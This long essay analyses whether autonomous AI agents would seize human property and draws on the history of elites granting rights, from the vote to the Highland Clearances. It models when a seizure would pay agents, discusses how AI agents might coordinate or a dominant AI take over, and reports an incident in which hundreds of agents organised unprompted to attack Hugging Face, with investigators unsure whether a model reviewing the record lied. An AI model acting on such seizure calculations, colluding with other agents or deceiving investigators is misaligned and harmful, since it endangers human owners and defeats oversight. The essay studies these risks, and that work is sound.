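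Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, as historical evidence. The government nationalised industry without compensation, took produce from peasants and suppressed private trade. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 per cent of their people.

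Historians confirm a disaster on this scale but give it more than one cause. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income from 1913 to 1928 and found that the economy did even worse in the civil war than earlier estimates suggested. But an article on the economics site VoxEU lists war, civil war, economic isolation and a collapse of state capacity in the same few years, followed by famine in 1921. Confiscation surely made things worse, but the income totals don't show by how much.

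The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were producing. A peasant who expects to lose his grain has a reason to plant less. AI agents that robbed only idle human owners would take nothing from anyone whose work they needed, so output would fall only if working agents expected the same treatment. When Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, he didn't give the landlords their estates back. The economy recovered under rules that protected some owners and permanently excluded others. Assadi is probably right that complex economies need secure property, but the Soviet recovery suggests that they don't need to protect every existing owner.

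Assadi also argues that property rights don't come from human instinct, so AI agents could want them even if their minds were very different from ours. Hunter-gatherers have little private property, and a skilled hunter who refuses to share meat may face ridicule, then exclusion and sometimes murder. Assadi concludes that property arose because it helps large societies coordinate. That is some comfort, but hunters share because luck varies from one hunt to the next, so their rules suit the way they get food. An economy of AI agents could also develop rules that suit its own production and leave no place for human owners.

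### How much risk would cancel the gain?

Even a small risk of being the next target could cancel out what AI agents would gain by seizing human property. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the world's total wealth is 10,000, of which humans hold 500 and 100 equally strong AI agents hold 95 each. If the agents seize the human share and divide it equally, each has 100. But having done this once, they are more likely to do it again to some of their own group. If the seizure adds 5 percentage points to an agent's chance of later losing everything, the agent can expect to keep 95 on average, which is what it had before.

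Suppose humans hold a share *h* of all wealth, and joining a seizure of their property adds *p* to an agent's chance of becoming a later victim. As a fraction of what it would hold if agents split all wealth equally, an agent has 1 − *h* if it leaves humans alone and can expect 1 − *p* if it joins the seizure. It therefore gains from joining only if *p* is smaller than *h*.

The seizure could also shrink the economy. If it destroys a fraction *d* of all wealth, an agent gains by joining only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 − *h*. When *p*, *d* and *h* are small, this means roughly that *p* + *d* must be less than *h*.

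| Human share of wealth (*h*) | Highest added risk at which seizure still pays, if nothing is lost | The same, if 2% of wealth is lost | The same, if 5% of wealth is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| 5% | 5% | 3% | Seizure never pays |
| 1% | 1% | Seizure never pays | Seizure never pays |

With a human share of 5 per cent, a modest risk or loss of output is enough to make the agents leave humans alone. The table also seems to show that humans are safer when they own less, because there is less to take, but *p* and *d* would probably shrink along with *h*. Investors who would panic if a coalition seized half the world's wealth might hardly notice the seizure of a hundredth, especially if its owners traded little with anyone. The temptation would be greatest at the start, when humans own nearly everything, and their safety would then depend partly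 on the agents still being too weak to act.

Small takings are harder to deter. If the agents took only a tenth of human wealth in the 5 per cent case, each would gain about half of 1 per cent, so an added risk of about half of 1 per cent would cancel the gain. But a modest tax on human holdings might add no risk, since investors already live with taxes. Assadi accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be rational, and he cites Jefferson's plan for Cherokee land as an example. His argument works better against sudden, total seizure than against a tax that rises a little every decade.

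The strongest agent has the least to fear. It may be confident that nobody could rob it, in which case *p* is close to zero and only a loss of output would restrain it. It may also be able to demand more than an equal share of the spoils. Suppose one agent holds 19 per cent of all wealth and can take the whole 5 per cent that humans hold. Its share would grow to 24 per cent, so it would gain at any added risk below 21 per cent.

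Assadi argued that strong agents still depend on weaker ones. Filan imagined an economy in which the most capable agents made up 60 per cent of the workforce and weaker agents made up the other 40. If the weaker agents saw humans lose everything, Assadi suggested, they might stage something like a general strike, or at least demand higher wages. If they did an eighth less work and output fell in proportion, the economy would shrink by 5 per cent. That would cancel what the strongest agents gained by seizing a 5 per cent human share, but only if the loss lasted. They would keep the seized property for good, so a strike that ended after a year would cost them far less than they had gained.

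Filan pointed out that the strongest agents could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Human conquerors can't replace a population this way, so AI agents may find conquest more tempting. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, and agents facing seizure could destroy their own data centre and leave nothing worth taking. Filan expected owners to guard valuable computers better. Assadi also argued that some simple, repetitive work will always suit small, cheap agents, so a conqueror who destroyed them would have to build new ones. This is plausible, but it protects the agents that do such work, and humans benefit only if those agents treat an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

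### Cutting out only the useless

Filan's main objection is that AI agents wouldn't leave these humans their property, because there is an obvious difference between those who do some useful work and those who do none. An agent that works could see the others lose everything and still feel safe, because the economy would suffer if that agent lost its property and stopped working. In the calculation above, *p* would be close to zero for every agent with a job.

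Assadi replies that no agent's job will last. Better agents will eventually replace today's useful ones, which will still own their savings but, like the humans, contribute nothing. An agent that expects to outlive its usefulness therefore has a reason to oppose any rule that lets useful agents take everything from those who contribute nothing.

If agents could be upgraded indefinitely, they wouldn't need to worry about retirement. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can design AI systems to be easy to improve, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be. Filan seems right that AI systems would be easier to upgrade, but Assadi's point only requires that humans can be upgraded enough to stay useful, even if it costs more. Assadi also argued that agents could become obsolete even after engineering reached its physical limits, because fashions and ways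 of running companies would keep changing, though he called this argument very speculative.

Assadi's reply answers the objection as Filan first put it. If AI keeps improving, usefulness is a poor guarantee of lasting safety, and agents that plan ahead will know this. How much that protects humans depends partly on when the agents expect to become obsolete. They would gain from a seizure immediately, while the danger to them would come only after they had stopped being useful. Suppose an agent spends its income each year, discounts future income at 3 per cent a year and expects to stay useful for 50 years. With a human share of 5 per cent and no loss of output from the seizure, it would join at any added risk below about 22 per cent. If it expected to be obsolete in five years, the limit would be about 6 per cent. The reply is therefore strongest when AI improves quickly, but rapid improvement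 also makes it more likely that one system will outgrow all the others and have nobody to fear.

The agent must also care about keeping its own property. Many humans want a long and comfortable retirement, but an AI agent might instead want some project to succeed and be content to hand its assets to a more capable successor with the same aim. Such an agent wouldn't mind becoming obsolete, so it would have no reason to protect others who are obsolete.

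The fear of being robbed by later agents gives AI agents a reason to spare humans only if taking human property would increase that risk. They gain nothing by sparing humans if the agents of 2100 will rob their predecessors whenever they would benefit, but they gain a good deal if those later agents will respect old titles as long as nobody has broken the custom. Assadi relies on the second possibility when he describes secure property as a focal point.

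People's own behaviour gives some reason to doubt that AI agents would leave property with humans to set a precedent. Filan observed that humans who expect more powerful AI systems could stop killing pigs, to set an example of how the strong should treat the weak, but few do. He believed that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians either. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about the matter, that animals kill one another and so don't follow the rule themselves, and that AI agents will know from the start that successors are coming. He also said that he might have to reconsider becoming a vegetarian again. His objections are fair, but the example still shows that people can understand an argument about precedent and go on acting as before.

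Assadi also invokes Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines beginning "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler until the regime began targeting Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. Assadi takes this as a lesson that attacks on rights spread further than their supporters expect. But Niemöller learned it too late to help the first victims, and AI agents would have to learn it before the first seizure of human property for it to protect human owners.

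### One dominant agent, or many that act as one

Grace's standing majority can't restrain an agent that is stronger than all the others combined. Assadi agrees that if one AI system could provide for itself without the rest of the economy, property law would give it no reason to spare anyone, so he tries to estimate how likely such a system is. The researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled an AI that improves its own software. In their model, improvement accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort, and fades if it doubles less than once.

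Assadi thinks recent history suggests the two outcomes are about equally likely. But he expects a runaway to be harder, because an AI that improved itself very quickly would have to rely on the chips it already had and generate its own data. His personal estimate of the chance of a runaway is 5 to 10 per cent. In the AXRP interview, he estimated the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AI agents have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The main danger he had in mind was a single dominant AI or a tightly coordinated society of AIs.

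He otherwise expects AI agents to enter the economy gradually. When he wrote, AI models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. Because AI systems don't gain abilities in the order that humans do, he expects a period in which agents and humans need each other and use the same courts and banks. The agents would then find it hard to leave that system, even after human work had lost its value. The length of this period matters because agents that had traded under human law for fifty years would have savings and contracts that depended on it, while agents that had done so for two years might not.

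Having many agents removes the danger of a single master but makes it more likely that at least one will attempt a seizure. Filan supposed that each agent had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying. If 200 agents act independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is above 99 per cent. A failed attempt might do little harm, or even strengthen the law if the other agents punished it. After a successful one, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi conceded that a chain reaction was possible, but hoped that the agents would police one another.

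Policing requires cooperation, and agents that cooperate well enough could also rob humans together. Assadi argues that AI agents won't coordinate perfectly, because even fully rational parties can't always prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, and can't always bind themselves to keep a promise. Assadi doubts that AI agents could solve both problems by showing one another their code, as some people expect, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems that run on them. Agents might also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI whose only task is to enforce their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it.

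He is probably right that some obstacles will remain. But AI agents could rob humans without perfect coordination if they could credibly promise to take only human property and never one another's. *p* would then fall to zero for all of them. Human owners are therefore safest when AI agents cooperate well enough to catch thieves, but not well enough to rob humans together and trust one another to stop there. Nobody knows whether advanced agents would stay within that range, and better tools for keeping promises would tend to push them out of it.

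Assadi compares AI agents and humans to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better at coordination, and the man may never understand how the company works, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi concludes that parties can trade at whatever level they understand, provided that they start in the same legal system. But Amazon has no army, and the government that protects the ice-cream seller could also shut Amazon down. The comparison would be closer if Amazon also ran the police and the courts.

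There is a little evidence about how AI agents behave in groups. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But the research institute METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board had joined an attack on another AI company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The incident shows that agents can organise in large numbers without being asked to, which makes coordination look less difficult than Assadi suggests.

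This case can't show that agents with different owners, aims and savings would do the same, because these agents all came from one developer, faced the same test and had no property to lose. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators also relied heavily on one of the models involved to read the record and weren't sure they would have noticed if it had lied.

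Andrew Hall, who studies political economy at the rival company Anthropic, wrote on X that the agents had put collective efforts ahead of individual goals, according to Mother Jones. Axios reports that when the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. Agents like these would be harder to restrain in the way Assadi describes, where each agent holds back because it fears for its own property. They might behave differently, though, if they had property of their own.

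### Where the line would fall

Agents that want to protect obsolete owners may still not want to protect human ones. They could adopt a rule that protects every AI agent's property, whether or not the agent works, but excludes humans. Grace considers this the main danger when many powerful agents share a society. If everyone can see who would be robbed and who wouldn't, potential robbers don't have to organise in secret, because each expects the others on its side to join. They also have less reason to fear being robbed next if there is no other equally clear division, because the robbery then looks like a special case rather than a precedent.

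She therefore thinks humans would be safer among a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, with friendships and business ties among all of them. She also thinks it would be a serious mistake to give humans and AI agents different laws from the beginning. Hanson's advice about integrating uploads rests on the same concern. An upload, though, would blur the line between human and machine because it would be a former human living as a machine, whereas an AI agent was never human.

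Assadi doubts that society would naturally divide into humans against AI agents. Societies can divide along many lines, and most of these divisions never lead to war. He expects mixed coalitions of humans and agents at first, and later perhaps rival coalitions of AI agents alone. He argues that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from threats that one side feels bound to carry out. He treats the killing of the Tasmanians as the clearest exception, and notes that they and the British had never shared a system of property. In the AXRP interview, he accepts that AI agents could develop nationalist ideologies. In his view, the surest way to create a division is to keep AI agents as property, because slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. In Haiti in 1804, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained.

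Equal rights would remove that grievance, but courts and banks could still easily tell humans, who need food and air, from AI agents, which need chips and electricity. People can convert to another religion or have a family of mixed nationality, but few could become AI agents unless uploading became practical. This division need not lead to conflict, but anyone who wanted to use it could. A division between older and newer AI agents would be harder to draw, since there might be hundreds of versions and no agreed place to separate them. A coalition of AI agents that took humans' property could therefore hardly find a better place to stop if it wanted to reassure its members that they would not be next.

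Owning companies jointly with AI agents would protect humans less than it might seem. Suppose an agent owns 10 per cent of a company, other agents own 70 per cent and humans own 20. If the agents cancel the human shares, the first agent's stake rises to 12.5 per cent. The company keeps running, and the agents can see from the share register which entries to delete. Humans would be better protected if cancelling their property also caused losses for others. For example, a bank that had lent to AI agents against human-owned land would lose its security if human titles became worthless, and the bank's creditors would suffer too. If many AI agents held claims that depended on human titles, it would be hard to cancel those titles without harming the agents as well.

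Humans who own little are in a more awkward position, because the measures that would help them tend to distinguish humans from AI agents again. A government could treat both alike by taxing everyone's wealth at the same rate and paying every person the same amount. But agents can copy themselves, and if each copy counted as a person, most of the money would go to them. If the government paid only humans instead, it would be taking money from AI agents and giving it to a separate class of people who did no work, and each payment would remind the agents of that distinction.

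## Why did powerful groups extend rights to ordinary people, and would those reasons survive?

People with little property would depend on votes, courts and public payments if nobody needed their work. Most such people have these protections because rulers granted them during the past two centuries. If rulers did so out of fear or need, later rulers might withdraw the protections once that reason was gone.

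The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. North and colleagues argue that elites turned their privileges into rights to protect themselves from one another, and later found it useful to extend those rights to other people. The two accounts imply different outcomes for a majority that could neither rebel nor do useful work.

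### The vote as a lasting promise

A poor majority that can vote will probably tax the rich, so it is puzzling that the rich ever let it vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites did so to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered the poor money instead, but nobody would have trusted them to keep paying.

*Institutional Change and Democratization* (Acemoglu, 2019) sets out a version of the model with two groups, a rich elite that makes all the decisions and a poorer majority. The elite receives a share θ of total income, and the majority receives the remaining 1 − θ. If the majority revolts, it always wins and takes everything, but the fighting permanently destroys a fraction μ of the economy, leaving the majority with 1 − μ. The majority therefore gains from revolting when θ is greater than μ. For example, if the elite receives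 half of all income and a revolt would destroy 30 per cent of the economy, revolting raises the majority's income from 50 to 70 per cent of the original total.

People can only sometimes organise a revolt. In the model, μ is the share of the economy that a revolt would destroy. It is usually 1, so nobody revolts. Occasionally a war or a slump makes organising easier and μ falls. The elite can then tax itself and share out the money to prevent a revolt, but it has no reason to continue when the danger passes.

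Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the elite is a tenth of the population, and the highest workable tax takes 60 per cent of everyone's income and pays it back in equal amounts. The majority's income then rises from 50 to 74, more than the 70 it would get by revolting. But suppose the elite pays only in years when a revolt threatens, which come one year in ten, and people value each year's income 5 per cent less than the previous year's. The promise is then worth only about 53 a year, and the majority revolts. Payments alone would prevent a revolt only if the threat recurred in at least 83 years out of 100. The vote solves the problem because it lets the majority set the tax even after the threat has passed.

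The threat of revolt can win people income without winning them political rights. In the model, a majority that is always ready to revolt is less likely to get the vote, because everyone knows the elite will have to keep redistributing income to it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe. Bismarck gave workers a welfare state, but parliament couldn't appoint ministers and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land when their governments feared communism after the Second World War. South Korea's reform covered half of its farmland and Taiwan's about a quarter, but neither country became a democracy until much later.

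### How good is the evidence that elites were afraid?

Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Luddite riots, the Peterloo massacre and the Swing riots came in the two decades before the first reform. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, told parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted to "prevent the necessity of revolution". The Hyde Park riots of 1866 preceded the second reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency.

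The timing was similar elsewhere. Workers in the streets of Paris forced reluctant republican leaders to accept universal male suffrage in 1848. Germany's old rulers gave way in 1918 and 1919, when the economy was collapsing and army units were in revolt. Sweden stayed out of the First World War, but its conservatives conceded full parliamentary government in 1918 after the revolution in Russia, an economic crisis and large workers' protests.

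These cases make it hard to believe that elites were simply persuaded by new ideas about equality. Rousseau's and Paine's writings had circulated throughout Europe for decades, but reform came when there was unrest. Still, Grey was trying to win over a parliament full of landowners, and a warning about revolution was a good argument whether or not he feared one himself. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe the US evidence as more mixed.

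In *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?* (2010), the economist Thomas Apolte also criticises the theory for treating the majority as though it were a single person. A rebel risks his life, but people who stay at home share in the gains, so even a desperately poor population may not rebel. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the rebels can exclude anyone who didn't take part from the gains. That removes the incentive to stay at home, but people might still hold back because they expect others to do so. Apolte's objection suggests that inequality matters less than whether people can organise, and a government with better surveillance could stop them long before any fighting began.

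Votes for women also fit the theory badly. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution, despite bombing railway stations and cutting telegraph lines. They attribute women's suffrage mainly to changing social values, and add that it did little to shift income from rich to poor. So elites will sometimes grant rights to people they don't fear, at least when they lose little by doing so.

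### Rights that elites made for themselves

North and colleagues dispute that elites gave anything up when they extended rights. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as one group with one interest, but North and colleagues think its members worried mostly about each other. Shared rights gave these members a common interest in resisting attacks on any one of them, as with the English landowners.

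On this account, the reform of 1832 was largely a deal among elites. It took seats from decayed boroughs, where a landowner might control a handful of voters, and gave them to industrial towns such as Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds. Only about 813,000 people in a population of some 24 million could vote afterwards, so it is hard to describe the reform as handing power to the masses. But North and colleagues accept that it helped mobilise ordinary people, and that popular pressure was important in the later reforms.

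Their account best fits the right to form a company. In the early nineteenth century, American state legislatures granted corporate charters one at a time, often with a local monopoly. Bank promoters paid the state large fees for charters or gave it shares in the bank. Income from these fees and shares made up more than a fifth of public revenue in several states, and as much as half in some. Politicians could also use charters to reward friends and keep opponents out. Critics wanted to end this system by letting anyone who met the same conditions form a company, and New York wrote that rule into its constitution in 1846.

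Rival factions feared that whichever of them controlled the legislature would use charters to stay in power. Opening charters to everyone removed that advantage, so this reform didn't depend on anyone's fear of the poor. Ordinary people could then use the new freedom for their own purposes. France still banned membership of the socialist International in 1872, but by the 1880s it tolerated radical workers' parties.

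North and colleagues say less about why elites extended these rights to people far outside their own circle. They write that wider access can raise output, and that party leaders hoped to win the votes of the people they enfranchised. In 1867, for instance, the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a more radical reform than the one his party had just helped to defeat.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli extended the franchise to win votes. The reform increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think Disraeli expected reform to come anyway and wanted to limit the damage. That seems the better explanation, although he could have been seeking votes and misjudged which voters would be grateful.

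The two accounts may therefore explain different reforms. Rivalry among elites explains much about the 1832 Reform Act and company law, while unrest explains more about the reforms that gave workers the vote. Those reforms matter most to people without property.

### Did states grant rights because they needed soldiers?

Some historians and social scientists attribute better government to war. As armies grew larger and more expensive, rulers needed more money and men. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers had to make concessions to merchants and bankers to get the money. By a similar argument, a state that relies on ordinary people to fight must eventually give them a say in government.

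North and colleagues point out that rulers had always wanted bigger armies, and that most never granted secure rights to anyone. Spain had an enormous army and navy but financed them through personal connections at court. Russia paid for its army by giving land to the men who served. If military need produced rights in Britain, something else about Britain must have helped.

They illustrate this with the supply of the British navy. In 1665 one official, Denis Gauden, was owed more than £425,000 for food he had bought on credit, and suppliers depended on their connection with him to get paid. Later the navy paid with bills that suppliers could sell for cash in the financial market. Several large firms could then compete for its business, and if the navy paid late, its next loan would cost more. The food improved so much that a British fleet could blockade the French coast for six months during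 the Seven Years' War, whereas earlier fleets had managed about a month. The need to win wars made the state keep its promises only to suppliers and lenders, and the sailors gained better food but no political rights.

Mass armies came later, and the need for them depended partly on technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), the political scientists Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage assembled data on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew much larger once railways could move and supply them, and that the French Revolution had surprisingly little effect on the share of people in the military. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made very large armies less useful, and armies shrank.

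This evidence about the size of armies shows that states needed millions of soldiers for little more than a century, but it doesn't show that soldiers won the vote by serving. Democracies mostly kept universal suffrage after their armies shrank, which counts against the idea that voting rights disappear as soon as the state stops needing conscripts. But these states still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and still needed people to staff the police and a smaller army.

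### What a revolt is worth when machines do the fighting

The German elites of 1918 had lost control of some of their soldiers. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove this danger if the machines obeyed their owners. The revolt model gives a rough idea of what that would mean for the majority.

The following adaptation is only an illustration and isn't part of Acemoglu's model. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the majority with nothing if it fails. The majority can then expect *p*(1 − μ) from revolting, so the elite can prevent a revolt by leaving the majority at least that share of income. In the table, a revolt always destroys 40 per cent of the economy, and the size of the economy before automation is 100.

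| Who does the fighting | Chance of success (*p*) | Smallest share that prevents revolt | Size of the economy | What that share is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers and police | 50% | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Machines | 1% | 0.6% | 100 | 0.6 |
| Machines | 1% | 0.6% | 1,000 | 6 |
| Machines | 1% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 30 |

The majority must receive 30 per cent of income when soldiers are human, but only 0.6 per cent when machines replace them. If the economy also grows 50-fold, from 100 to 5,000, the majority's income stays at 30 while the elite's rises from 70 to 4,970.

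People could therefore lose nearly all their bargaining power without becoming poorer. But the economy would have to grow 50-fold to keep their income the same, or 500-fold if *p* fell to 0.1 per cent. An income of 30 would also buy less than it once did if AI agents or their owners bid up the price of land and energy, as in the earlier example of the worker who couldn't afford food. And a share of 0.6 per cent would leave the majority little to spend on lawyers, newspapers or political campaigns when richer people opposed it.

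These figures are the least that elites would give the majority out of fear of revolt. They might give more out of sympathy, habit or respect for the law. The figures also depend heavily on what happens to rebels who fail. If failed rebels kept the income they had before, they would lose nothing by trying, and the majority would stand to gain from revolt whenever it received less than 60 per cent, however small the chance of success. Automated force weakens the majority both by making revolts fail and by making it easier to find and punish participants.

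In 2026 governments still rely on people to patrol streets, make arrests, guard prisons and keep weapons supplied and repaired. Some attacks already need very little human labour. For example, hundreds of AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. But controlling a hostile city is very different from breaking into a company's computers. It would still take many thousands of people willing to follow the government's orders, and some of them would have relatives among the residents.

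The majority could lose this protection long before machines replaced every soldier. Suppose a government could hold a city with 200 technicians instead of 20,000 police officers. Each technician would be harder to replace, so a few refusals could stop the operation. But with only 200 people to recruit, the government could choose them for their loyalty, afford to make them rich and house their families somewhere safe. The technicians would join what North and colleagues call the dominant coalition. They would have a good deal of bargaining power but little reason to use it for anyone else.

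The calculation assumes that the elite controls the machines. If autonomous AI agents controlled them, the human elite would be in the majority's position, with a small chance of winning and a correspondingly small guaranteed share.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

States depend on their people for more than soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because these institutions couldn't function without them. They expect AI to weaken this dependence gradually, without any AI system planning to seize power.

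Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways a state needs its citizens. It taxes their income, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It recruits its soldiers and police from the population, so it can't treat people too badly without risking disobedience or a coup. And it relies on officials and judges who can use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems earned the money, did the policing and decided the cases, a government could neglect its citizens and still raise revenue, keep order and run its courts. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can raise money without taxing many people.

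This outcome could come about even if no government wanted it. A country that kept people in its army or civil service might fall behind one that automated those jobs, so each would have a reason to automate too. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who voted on them. Citizens might have less crime and better public services, and it could take them a long time to notice that they no longer had much influence.

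Redistribution could support people who lost their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make them more dependent on the state. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens needs their cooperation, but if they lived on its payments instead, they would have to rely on its goodwill.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made a related argument in his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Large democracies are very recent, and most states in history had nothing like them. If industrialisation made democracy possible by making ordinary people's work and cooperation more valuable, then automation could make undemocratic states the norm again. Two centuries of democratic progress would then be a poor guide to what happens once labour has lost its value.

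Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes what elites might do in an extreme case, which he presents as a tail risk rather than a forecast. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and more populous countries have usually been able to produce and fight more. If AI and robots ended this dependence, he argues, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a universal basic income. He worries more about the people who control AI than about AI escaping control.

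South Korea and Taiwan show how hard it is to test such arguments. Kulveit and colleagues say that both countries needed educated workers, which led to investment in schools and, about two generations later, to democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson say that fear of communism led both to land reform, which made revolt less likely and so delayed democracy. Both explanations may be partly right. But automation directly threatens people's lasting gains if those came mainly from the need for workers. If they came mainly from fear, they depend on whether people can still frighten their government.

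Being needed has also done little by itself to protect people. Slaves had no rights even though their owners needed them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states which depended on people have still seized their property and killed them in large numbers. They claim only that dependence set a limit, because a state that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. Being needed helps people more when they can also refuse to cooperate, for instance by going on strike, but they usually have to be allowed to organise first.

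### Would it be too cheap to refuse?

A much richer economy would make generosity easier, which is probably the best reply to Carvalho's pessimism about basic income. In the example above, the elite could give the majority 90, three times its old income, for 1.8 per cent of an economy of 5,000. Many rich people already give away a larger share than that. Elites who felt only mild sympathy for everyone else, or disliked the thought of mass poverty, might be willing to pay.

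This reply is weaker if people need land and energy that machines could use more profitably, because the cost of supporting people would then rise along with the economy. It also works much better for income than for the vote. A payment of 1.8 per cent costs the elite only that much, but a majority of voters might tax everyone at 60 per cent. The richer the elite becomes, the more it stands to lose from an election, so Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of women's suffrage, that it cost the rich little, would not apply.

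Elites who had nothing to fear could therefore give the majority a comfortable living and still take away its power to demand one. Bismarck's Germany combined welfare payments with limited political rights, but its rulers kept paying partly because they faced a large socialist party. A future majority might have only the elite's goodwill to rely on, so its income could be high but insecure.

### Would existing rights hold?

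Most people in rich democracies already have the vote, so elites who wanted to exclude them would have to take it away or make it meaningless. That may be harder than refusing to grant it in the first place.

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 paper assumes that the vote is permanent once granted. They know that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. Their argument that the vote works as a promise depends on this assumption, which hasn't always held. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *Theory of Political Transitions* that many Latin American coups specifically aimed to reduce redistribution. Such coups could fail if enough soldiers refused to take part.

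If fear of revolt explains why workers got the vote, automated force removes the original reason for granting it and makes it easier to take back. That explanation is the more worrying one for people with little property. Officials and judges might go on obeying the law out of habit or conviction, so these people wouldn't necessarily lose their rights immediately. But they would have less and less power to stop anyone who decided to ignore the law.

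The majority has better prospects under the elite-interest account of North and colleagues, as long as elites remain divided. Suppose several AI companies, a government and some holders of old fortunes each fear that a rival will take control of the automated army. They might all prefer to let elections decide who commands it, because any of them could lose a fight over it. Every faction would then want voters' support, even if it had no use for their labour. The American factions that opened company charters to everyone also feared each other more than they feared the public.

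Elites could, however, settle their disputes without consulting everyone. They might give votes only to shareholders or taxpayers, or divide control of the machines by treaty. Rivalry gives elites a reason to accept rules that bind them all, but those rules needn't include people who have nothing to offer them. In the nineteenth century, the people newly included offered investment, skills, taxes and sometimes military service. A majority with no useful work or force to offer would have only its votes, which would matter only while whoever controlled the machines accepted election results.

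Large property owners would be among the elites as long as humans controlled the machines. If autonomous AI agents formed the ruling coalition instead, these owners could take only limited reassurance from the history of reform. Elites usually created shared rights for themselves first, and the people they later admitted could nearly always offer them something or harm them.

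## How were people without force or useful labour treated?

Before the nineteenth century, most people had no vote and no court they could rely on, so they looked to a patron for protection. North and colleagues write that people outside the ruling coalition took their social identity from a patron, as the king's man or the duke's man. If another lord's tenant stole a peasant's cow, the peasant couldn't form an association with his neighbours and sue. He went to his own lord, who might settle the matter with the other lord or threaten the thief. The lord's clients paid him, and his place among the powerful depended on having a following, so he could lose both if he abandoned them.

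Justice of this kind depends on who is asking for it. North and colleagues cite research on corruption in India to argue that a limited access order can't issue even a driving licence without regard to who the applicant is. The people who offered protection were often also oppressors. In the American South after slavery, for example, white landowners used patronage both to dominate black people and to protect them.

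These people were excluded, but the elite needed their labour, so rulers passed harsh laws to keep them rather than get rid of them. After the Black Death, the English Parliament capped wages and made it harder for workers to leave their employers. Russia's law code of 1649 let lords reclaim runaway serfs no matter how long ago they had fled.

People's lives could even depend on being useful. In his AXRP interview, Assadi told a story in which the Mongol conquerors of northern China planned to kill the farmers and turn the land into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the khan, persuaded them that the farmers were worth more alive, as taxpayers. Yelü's admirers may have exaggerated his part. The same reasoning would have favoured killing the farmers if sheep or horses had brought in more than they did.

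Three later populations are closer comparisons for people whose labour and military service no powerful group wants. Tenants in the Scottish Highlands owned no land, so they resemble the many people today who own little. The Cherokees held land under treaties with the United States, so they are a better comparison for human property owners. Aboriginal Tasmanians had lived on their island for tens of thousands of years, but the British never recognised any of it as theirs.

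### The Highland tenants

A Highland chief collected rent from his tenants and could call on them to fight for him. This arrangement officially ended after 1746, when government troops defeated the last Jacobite rising, an attempt to restore the Stuart kings. Parliament disarmed the clans and abolished the chiefs' private courts. Between about 1760 and 1860, landlords, many of them descended from the chiefs, removed the inhabitants of entire districts in the Highland Clearances.

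Devine (1987) attributes the Highland chiefs' eviction of their tenants more to growing demand for Highland goods in Britain's industrial towns than to the chiefs no longer needing soldiers. He accepts that after the clans' defeat, landlords could more easily treat land as an economic resource rather than a source of military power. But he finds no automatic link between the defeat and the evictions, and major changes began about two decades later.

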